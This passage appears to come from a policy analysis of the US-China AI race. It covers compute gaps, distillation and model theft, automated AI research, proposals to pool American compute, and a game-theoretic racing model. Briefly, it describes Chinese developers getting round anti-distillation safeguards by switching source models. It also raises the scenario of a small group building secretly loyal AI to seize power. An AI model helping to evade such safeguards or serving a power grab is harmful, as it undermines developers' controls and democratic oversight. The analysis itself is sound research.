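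The estimate of *a* is very uncertain. For models from major developers, the same regression gives only a 2.2-fold improvement over the whole sample, but about 50-fold for the larger half of those models. Almost all the progress in the main estimate came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. The table gives the calculated lead in months for these rates, assuming compute quadruples every year.

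| Compute ratio | No shared progress | 1.6-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 11-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

The observed average lag of seven months is within the range for a compute ratio of seven, so shared methods could explain most of the puzzle. They would also make pooling compute more effective. At the middle rate, a Chinese project with half of OpenAI's compute would be about three months behind, or further behind if its chips were less efficient or it grew more slowly.

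Converting a compute gap into months this way works only if new methods spread quickly through published papers and the models themselves, as the AI Futures Project argues they do. If the leader keeps some methods secret, the follower needs more compute to make up for them. At the middle rate, we calculate that secret methods that made the leader's compute twice as effective would add about three months to its lead.

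### Distillation, hiring and theft

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers that a more capable model has generated. The follower gets good training examples without having to work out how to produce them.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, with reporting by Reuters). The same month, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

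Some evidence also comes from outside American AI companies and officials. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train models on answers from ChatGPT and other American systems. This shows that the practice is common, but not how many months it saves.

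Recent attempts to block distillation give a rough idea of its effect on China's lag. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because American safeguards had become more effective, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware suggests that an effective crackdown could lengthen China's lag to about nine months, from between three and six. The American rule on renting compute abroad also took effect in November, so its effect will be hard to separate from that of the safeguards. Chinese developers can also switch to distilling other models. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to distill.

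Hiring is another way to learn a competitor's methods, but it probably helps the United States more than China. Several prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to Qian. She estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

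Stealing a finished model would be the quickest way to shorten the lag. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on one hard drive. The thief would have the leader's model without paying to train it. But it would still need chips to run the model and develop the next one, and with fewer chips than the leader, it would start to fall behind again. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both methods and models but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute.

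Better security could therefore protect a lead, but very strict measures could slow the leader more than they slow the spread of its methods. The AI Futures Project expects, for example, that many researchers would quit if a government moved them to an isolated military base and banned their phones.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Moonshot's experience suggests that methods and distillation can't fully replace chips. The company rents compute to train its models and prefers suppliers abroad. It has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to compute abroad, and the capacity available in China could not make up the difference.

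By one estimate, Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, about six months later than Moonshot's usual schedule would suggest. If American developers kept up their pace, Moonshot's lag behind them would grow by about six months. That is large compared with China's average lag of seven months, though other Chinese laboratories rely less on chips abroad.

Moonshot is trying to avoid the delay by renting more compute in Europe, and it plans to ask Chinese chip makers about training on their processors. According to the same reporting, the new rental rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These accounts come from unnamed people, and both companies may have other reasons for being late, but the accounts are consistent with what Qian describes. She writes that the shortage leaves researchers in Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas, which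 also makes it harder to recruit people from the United States. A chip shortage can therefore slow the improvement of methods as well as the training of large models.

Chinese developers are also looking for designs that need less compute. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the design could make up for part of the shortage. But American laboratories could adopt it too, and they have more chips to use it on.

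## What automated AI research does to a compute advantage

AI developers still need people to decide what to try and to judge the results. If AI systems take over that work, a developer's chips will run both its researchers and their experiments. A project with twice as much compute could have twice as many researchers and run twice as many experiments, so its compute might determine how fast it improves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that if AI systems help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

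Whether he is right depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, and on whether AI systems get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find.

### Research labour and experiment compute

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu use one with two inputs, research labour (*L*) and the compute available for experiments (*K*). If both inputs have equal weight, it is:

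research effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily, for example because better researchers choose more useful experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. If σ is below 1, labour is a poor substitute for compute, and extra researchers soon have to wait for chips.

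Suppose a project starts with one unit of each input and doubles its labour while its compute stays fixed. If labour substitutes easily for compute (σ = 2), research effort rises to (½ + ½√2)², or about 1.46. If it substitutes poorly (σ = 0.5), research effort rises to 1 ÷ (½ + ¼), or about 1.33. The table extends the calculation to larger increases in labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
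|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 (hard) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute makes little difference when a laboratory doubles its staff, but a very large difference if automation multiplies research labour a thousandfold. If labour is hard to substitute for compute, even unlimited labour could at most double the project's research effort.

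Two other limits apply no matter how easily labour can replace experiments. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of progress. And if people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks slow down the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects and separates improvements that yield more AI research per chip from improvements that let AI do tasks only people could do before. By design, the model leaves out shortages of experiment compute.

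### Why a thousandfold increase in talent might give a 25-fold speed-up

The AI Futures Project estimates that multiplying the pool of research talent by 1,000, with every AI researcher as good as the best human ones, would speed up progress only 25 times. The number comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to *AI 2027*. They imagine a company with 30 times as many AI researchers as it had human ones, each working 30 times as fast, and estimate the effect step by step:

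| Change | Effect on the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | × 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | × 3 |
| Everyone is as good as the company's best researcher | × 2.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | × 0.25 to 0.95 |
| All four together | × 26 (90% interval 8 to 139) |

The 7 in the top row reflects the shortage of compute. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess from informal polls that a tenfold cut in compute would slow research to 40% of its normal speed, and a 30-fold cut to about 22%. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7.

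Kokotajlo and Lifland's evidence is thin. One of the polls had six respondents, all working on AI safety, and the 2.5 comes from asking eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A separate survey of five people at leading laboratories led to a similar estimate of 24 times, but it uses the same 2.5, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried a more detailed breakdown, which gave 417 times, and set it aside as too high. Their final estimate covers only software, meaning better algorithms and data, with compute held fixed. They expect AI progress as a whole to speed up about half as much.

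The AI Futures Project uses the result to argue that it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much human talent as the United States, but its own numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. By those numbers, a thousandfold increase in talent gives a 25-fold speed-up. If each doubling sped up progress by the same factor, doubling talent would make progress about 38% faster and quadrupling it would make progress 91% faster. Based on the polls, having five times as much compute for experiments would make research about 90% faster (calculations). Four times the talent would therefore help research about as much as five times the compute, though compute is also needed to train and run models.

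A better argument for the organisation's view is that an advantage in human talent would lose most of its value once AI systems did the research, while an advantage in compute would not.

### How a lead project might divide its compute

Dean's *Compute Forecast* estimates how a leading AI company would use its chips as it automated its research. The table gives shares of the company's total compute.

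| Use | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean forecasts that only 6% of the company's compute will go to running the AI researchers, enough for 600,000 copies at once, because he expects labour to be plentiful by then and experiments to be scarce. In his forecast, the company has 15 million H100e in late 2027. By calculation, its experiments alone use more than 5 million of these, which is more than all the compute China probably had at the end of 2026.

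Dean calls this part of his work a best guess, not an informed forecast, and its starting point is doubtful. He estimates that training runs used ten times as much compute as experiments in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Dean may count many trial runs as training. But if experiments already use most of the research compute, a company has fewer chips left to move from training to experiments, and automated research would run short of compute for experiments sooner than his forecast suggests.

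Laboratories are already using more compute to run AI systems for their own research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Two estimates of how well labour replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The data cover 27 cases, each for one company in one year.

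Measured this way, σ is 2.58. That is easy substitution, so a shortage of chips would not stop automated research from speeding up.

Whitfill and Wu then counted only full-size experiments, because a laboratory working on very large models may have to test its ideas at close to full size. They divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training to find how many of these experiments it could run. Models have grown so fast that the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though chips have become cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

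The two results point to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

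The effect of automated AI research on a compute advantage depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If they do so well, a project with many AI researchers and few chips could still improve quickly. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, works out what a 2,500-fold speed-up would take. AI researchers could achieve it through four improvements, each of which would be remarkable on its own: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each one, avoiding the bugs that ruin half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment.

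### When a small lead grows

Whitfill and Wu describe the pace of software improvement as follows:

rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, θ is a constant, and λ is at most 1 because parallel researchers duplicate work. The exponent φ measures how past improvements affect the next one. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

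Once AI systems do the research, better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, so a higher *A* also raises research effort. With easy substitution (σ above 1), this feedback makes progress accelerate if φ + λ is greater than 1. With hard substitution (σ below 1), the supply of experiments limits research effort, and progress accelerates only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because it would mean that progress kept accelerating even with a fixed team of human researchers.

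In this example, two projects start with equally good software, but the leader has twice as much compute. The leader takes four months to double its software's efficiency for the first time, and the follower takes eight. Neither gets more chips or learns from the other. The table gives the leader's advantage in software efficiency under three assumptions about how long later doublings take.

| Each doubling takes | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 15 months |
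|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long as the last | 1.4× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| As long as the last | 1.7× | 2.8× | 3.7× |
| Three-quarters as long as the last | 1.9× | 9× | 175× |

A leader with twice the follower's compute never gets more than a twofold software advantage if diminishing returns to research outweigh the feedback from automating it. If the feedback is stronger, the follower soon falls too far behind to catch up.

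The result changes if the follower can always copy the leader's software after six months. If each doubling takes longer than the last, six months brings less and less progress, so the gap shrinks towards zero. If doublings come at a constant pace, the gap can't exceed 2.8-fold. But if they accelerate, the follower would still be 110-fold behind after 15 months (calculations), because the software it copied would already be obsolete.

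An acceleration would not last for ever. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model development where results are easy to check, then progress stalls because other parts have not kept up. Some parts also have a limit. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of its possible efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. A follower could catch up on these parts while the leader was stalled.

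The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, also allows for very different outcomes. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing people at nearly everything within months. In others, progress stops accelerating until the developer gets more compute. The model's expected date for fully automated coding is three to five years later than in the earlier forecasts, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups from AI before then.

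### What the laboratories' own measurements show

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures that Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages.

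Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But they measure Claude's share of the work, which doesn't show how much faster the research gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also speeds up the work it shares with people, so the real effect may be larger. However, The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In 2026 the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

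Other measures have risen quickly too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time in one test, and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a project can produce far more code than it has the chips to test.

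### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback needs to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort to keep up the pace. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (calculated from their figures). If every point made research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points would roughly double research effort, and progress could sustain itself.

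The productivity gain so far has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. By calculation, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

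The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster staff don't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs experiments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites evidence that people are bad at judging such gains. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, was reviewing an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research.

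The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point (a calculation), and a 9% gain would exceed it. But given OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding by AI, research effort may have grown much faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. The evidence therefore suggests that AI research was not yet accelerating by itself in 2026, but the margin is small compared with the errors in the data. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

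AI could speed up research substantially before a laboratory automates all of it, a possibility that METR criticised Anthropic's report for overlooking.

### A pooled Chinese project that starts behind

At the end of 2026, a project with every chip in China would have had roughly half to two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. As long as the feedback stays below the threshold, the project's position would resemble the top row of the two-project table. It would stay behind, but its software disadvantage would be no greater than its compute disadvantage, and copying methods would reduce the software disadvantage further. In that case, China would benefit from pooling its chips even if it did so late.

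If the feedback passed the threshold, starting late would matter much more. Suppose China matched the leader's compute but began automating its research six months later. If each doubling took three-quarters as long as the last, China's software would be 110-fold behind by the leader's fifteenth month. The gap would be the same if China copied the leader's software with a six-month delay. If each doubling instead took twice as long as the last, China would be only 1.5-fold behind by then and catching up (calculations). Even if a project with half the compute stole the leader's latest model, it would fall behind again much faster than it would today.

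The kind of chips China has would also put it at a disadvantage. Dean forecasts that in late 2027 the lead project will use about a third of its compute for running AI researchers, generating training data and monitoring. These tasks are inference, which Huawei's chips handle comparatively well. More than half will go to experiments and training runs, where Huawei's chips run at about half their rated speed. A Chinese project could therefore have plenty of AI researchers but too little compute to test their ideas.

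A project with half the leader's compute might also gain less than the leader from the same methods, even if it learned exactly how the leader trains its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent advances in AI methods bring larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

China would thus gain most from pooling its compute before AI takes over most of the research. But it can't know when that will happen, and its companies have to go without the chips for as long as it pools them.

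## What pooling American compute would change, and how a lead affects behaviour

Pooling compute would help the United States more than China. At the end of 2025, a project with every chip in China would have had about as much compute as OpenAI. A project that combined OpenAI with the next four American laboratories would have had about 6.1 million H100e, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. Supporters of a national AI project hope that pooling would lengthen the American lead. Critics doubt that it would lengthen the lead, or that a longer lead would make anyone more careful.

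### What the five laboratories have together

The total of 6.1 million is the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. It was a little over half of America's running compute. If OpenAI's compute quadruples every year, it will grow 3.5-fold on its own in 11 months, so pooling would save roughly that much time (calculations).

A single training run could not easily use all these chips, because they come from different makers. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI rely mainly on Nvidia and had a calculated combined total of about 3.4 million H100e, nearly twice OpenAI's alone. DeepMind mostly uses Google's TPUs, and Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips. A merged project could train its largest model on the Nvidia chips and use the others for experiments and inference.

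Research would also speed up by less than 3.5 times. A calculation from the informal polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for their *Takeoff Forecast* suggests that the same staff would work about 65% faster with 3.5 times the compute. A merged project would also have more researchers and could stop running the same experiments in five places, though nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their work overlaps.

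The government could go further and take chips from advertising systems and cloud customers. About 11.5 million H100e were probably running in the United States at the end of 2025, 6.6 times what OpenAI used (calculations). But most of the additional chips already earn money for their owners, who would expect compensation.

### What a project on the scale of Apollo could train

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much compute such a project could put into one training run by the end of 2027. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

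Berg and Ho assume that the government starts the project, that companies hand over their chips, and that spending reaches the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

One of Berg and Ho's two methods starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. It assumes that 80% goes to hardware and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. Running for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The other method extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales and assumes the project gets nearly all those chips, or 27 million H100e. Berg and Ho say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At 40% of rated 8-bit speed, the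 result is closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹ (a calculation).

A national project could carry out a training run of an estimated 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 500 times the largest run known at the time and 10,000 times GPT-4's. By the same estimate, it would reach this scale about two years early. Pooling existing chips, with no extra money, would account for about one of those years, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The newer laboratory estimates are fairly close to this, at 3.5 times as much compute and a gain of 11 months.

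The electricity estimate is less convincing. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7, and argue that the government could supply it from gas plants that companies already plan to build. That is about 0.27 kilowatts per H100e, while Nvidia's GB200 needs about 0.8. At the GB200's rate, the project would need about 23 gigawatts (calculations). Berg and Ho appear to have cut the power estimate to 40% because the chips do only 40% of their rated work, but a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Newer chips will use less power per H100e than the GB200, but electricity could still be a serious obstacle to putting the whole project on one site, the case they examined. Spreading it over many sites would make the power easier to find.

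Spending has also risen since 2025. The five hyperscalers invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, almost as much as an Apollo-sized project would spend in a year. The United States probably had 29 to 43 million H100e by the end of 2026 (a calculation), so it may already have passed the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027. Private companies already supply the money, so the government's main contribution could be control over who uses the chips. For example, the Defense Production Act lets the president put national defence orders ahead of other customers' orders.

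Berg and Ho list other obstacles. Developers have to make a series of intermediate test runs before a very large one, and money does little to shorten that series. A war over Taiwan could make a national project more likely while cutting off its supply of chips. Since the article came out, laboratories have moved much of their compute from main training runs to post-training, so a national project would be unlikely to spend 2 × 10²⁹ operations on a single run, and the number is best read as a measure of the project's size.

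### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson on whether Western governments should merge their countries' AGI projects. They call the note rough and its conclusions very uncertain.

The main argument for merging is that a larger lead over China would give the United States less reason to hurry. If it went faster early on, it could slow down later, when AI passes human level and mistakes become most dangerous. Merging would also end the race between Western companies, which have an incentive to neglect safety if that lets them release a model before their competitors.

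Hadshar and Davidson see several ways the extra speed could disappear. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing teams could mean fewer new ideas. China might pool its own compute in response, try harder to steal American models, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. Politics could also prevent the United States from using its lead, because politicians who justify a project as the way to beat China will find it hard to pause it, however far ahead it is.

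They also think that competition between Western companies does some good. It gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could reduce the harms of competition without a merger, and a merger would not end competition completely, since teams inside one project can race each other too.

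The effect of pooling on security is unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and probably the government's best defences. It would also be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier, before those defences were ready. Some of the risk grows with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to secure than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would probably do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have a stronger motive to steal from a merged project.

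Hadshar and Davidson's strongest objection is that one project would hold too much power. Competing companies have to sell good AI systems to the public, while a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice and expose misconduct, and the project would be closely tied to the government. In the worst case, a small group could build AI systems secretly loyal to it and use them to seize power. Laws could require the project to share its technology and accept oversight, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that anyone could enforce them against an organisation that powerful.

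Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many estimates. Someone who thinks one is much more likely could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if merging would reduce the pressure to rush.

### Would a Chinese response cancel the gain?

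Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond strongly enough that merging would not make an American win much more likely. They say they could be wrong if China lacked the compute to compete, and later estimates suggest that China does lack it. The table compares American projects with a Chinese project that has every chip in China. It assumes that each American laboratory's compute tripled in 2026 and that both sides' compute will triple every year after that. All the figures are calculated except OpenAI's total for 2025.

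| | American project (H100e) | Chinese project (H100e) | Ratio | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, OpenAI alone | 1.7 million | 1.9 million | 0.9 | None |
| End of 2025, five laboratories | 6.1 million | 1.9 million | 3.2 | 13 months |
| End of 2026, OpenAI alone | 5.2 million | 3.5 million | 1.5 | 4 months |
| End of 2026, five laboratories | 18 million | 3.5 million | 5.3 | 18 months |

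Even if China copied the American project completely, the United States would have a much larger lead in compute than it does with separate laboratories. The lead in capability would be shorter. If shared methods also made compute 3.5 times as effective every year, the 18-month lead would shrink to a calculated figure of about eight and a half months, and theft could shrink it further.

Bureaucracy alone would cancel the gain only if the merged project wasted more than 70% of its compute, leaving it with less useful compute than OpenAI alone. Delay is a more realistic danger. If the merger disrupted research for six months, it would use up more than half of the 11 months that pooling saved (calculations). Some of the best researchers might also refuse to work for the government.

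Opponents of a merger can reply that OpenAI alone probably had more compute at the end of 2026 than all of China, so the United States doesn't need to take such a risk with power to stay ahead. Supporters can answer that OpenAI's closest competitor is DeepMind, not a Chinese company. DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was a calculated gap of less than a month of growth behind OpenAI's, so OpenAI cannot slow down for long without losing first place to another American company.

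There are options between a full merger and separate companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that only trains base models and tests their safety. Several private companies would then adapt the models and sell access to them. Projects could instead stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Governments could also make the leader sell models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one to its competitors. These would be an estimated 10 to 20 months behind the leader's best, depending on how fast methods improve.

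### What exists in December 2026

The American government has not merged the laboratories, and there is no public sign that it plans to. Companies rent chips from their competitors, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, but each still trains its own models.

The closest thing to a step towards government compute is a national security memorandum from June 2026. It gave White House officials 90 days to plan how the government would get enough advanced computing, including its own high-security AI data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The government could eventually use these data centres for a national project, but the memorandum is about the needs of government agencies.

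The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, brings companies and the Department of Energy's laboratories together to use AI in science. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and others have promised it more than $2.4 billion. That is about 5% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, the full amount would rent 140,000 to 180,000 H100e for a year (calculations).

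On 29 September 2026, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of checks: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. None of these layers involves sharing chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, though their companies own much of the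 compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Despite its name, the task force coordinates policy and doesn't build AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that it has 120 days to make recommendations, which gives it until 1 February 2027. One of Clayton's priorities is a system, possibly mandatory, for companies to report harm caused by their AI.

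Trump has also said that the government "might" buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, which came without a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would give the government no right to decide how the company uses its chips.

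### A model of racing

A lead reduces the pressure to rush only under some conditions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives several of them from a mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest ability minus safety level finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

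A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team scores 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team scores 1 minus its enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's ability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The follower can beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. This gives it almost a 30% chance of winning safely, which is better than the zero it gets from losing. So the leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The follower cannot beat that even with no safety at all. The leader wins the race, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

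If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4. The follower could still overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, for an expected score of almost 0.2. But it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it has nothing to gain from taking the risk. With two teams that know each other's abilities, the general rule is:

leader's safety level = lead in ability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

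The table gives the calculated chance of disaster for different leads and levels of enmity.

| Lead in ability | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Close races are therefore the most dangerous in this model, and a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution. More teams make a close race more likely. If enmity is 1 and every team knows all the teams' abilities, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowing about abilities also makes the race more dangerous. If neither of the two teams knows either team's ability, the chance falls from 67% to 50% (calculations).

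The model supports one argument for merging American laboratories. They are in a very close race with each other, and merging them would leave China as the nearest rival, with a much larger gap. Pooling Chinese compute would have the opposite effect if it gave an American laboratory a closer rival than it has now.

But merging could also raise enmity. A researcher at OpenAI may not mind much if DeepMind builds safe AI first, whereas a government may see a Chinese victory as a disaster. By the rule above, if a merger made the lead five times as large, from 0.1 to 0.5, and also raised enmity fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, the leader would be no more careful than before. Some people fear a national project with a strong narrative about beating China, which could raise enmity in this way.

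The model's percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into the model's units. The model also assumes that safety work only slows a team down, although customers may prefer a safer product. It leaves out agreements between teams and assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A real leader could underestimate the danger and keep racing even when its lead would let it stop.

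### The two endings of *AI 2027*

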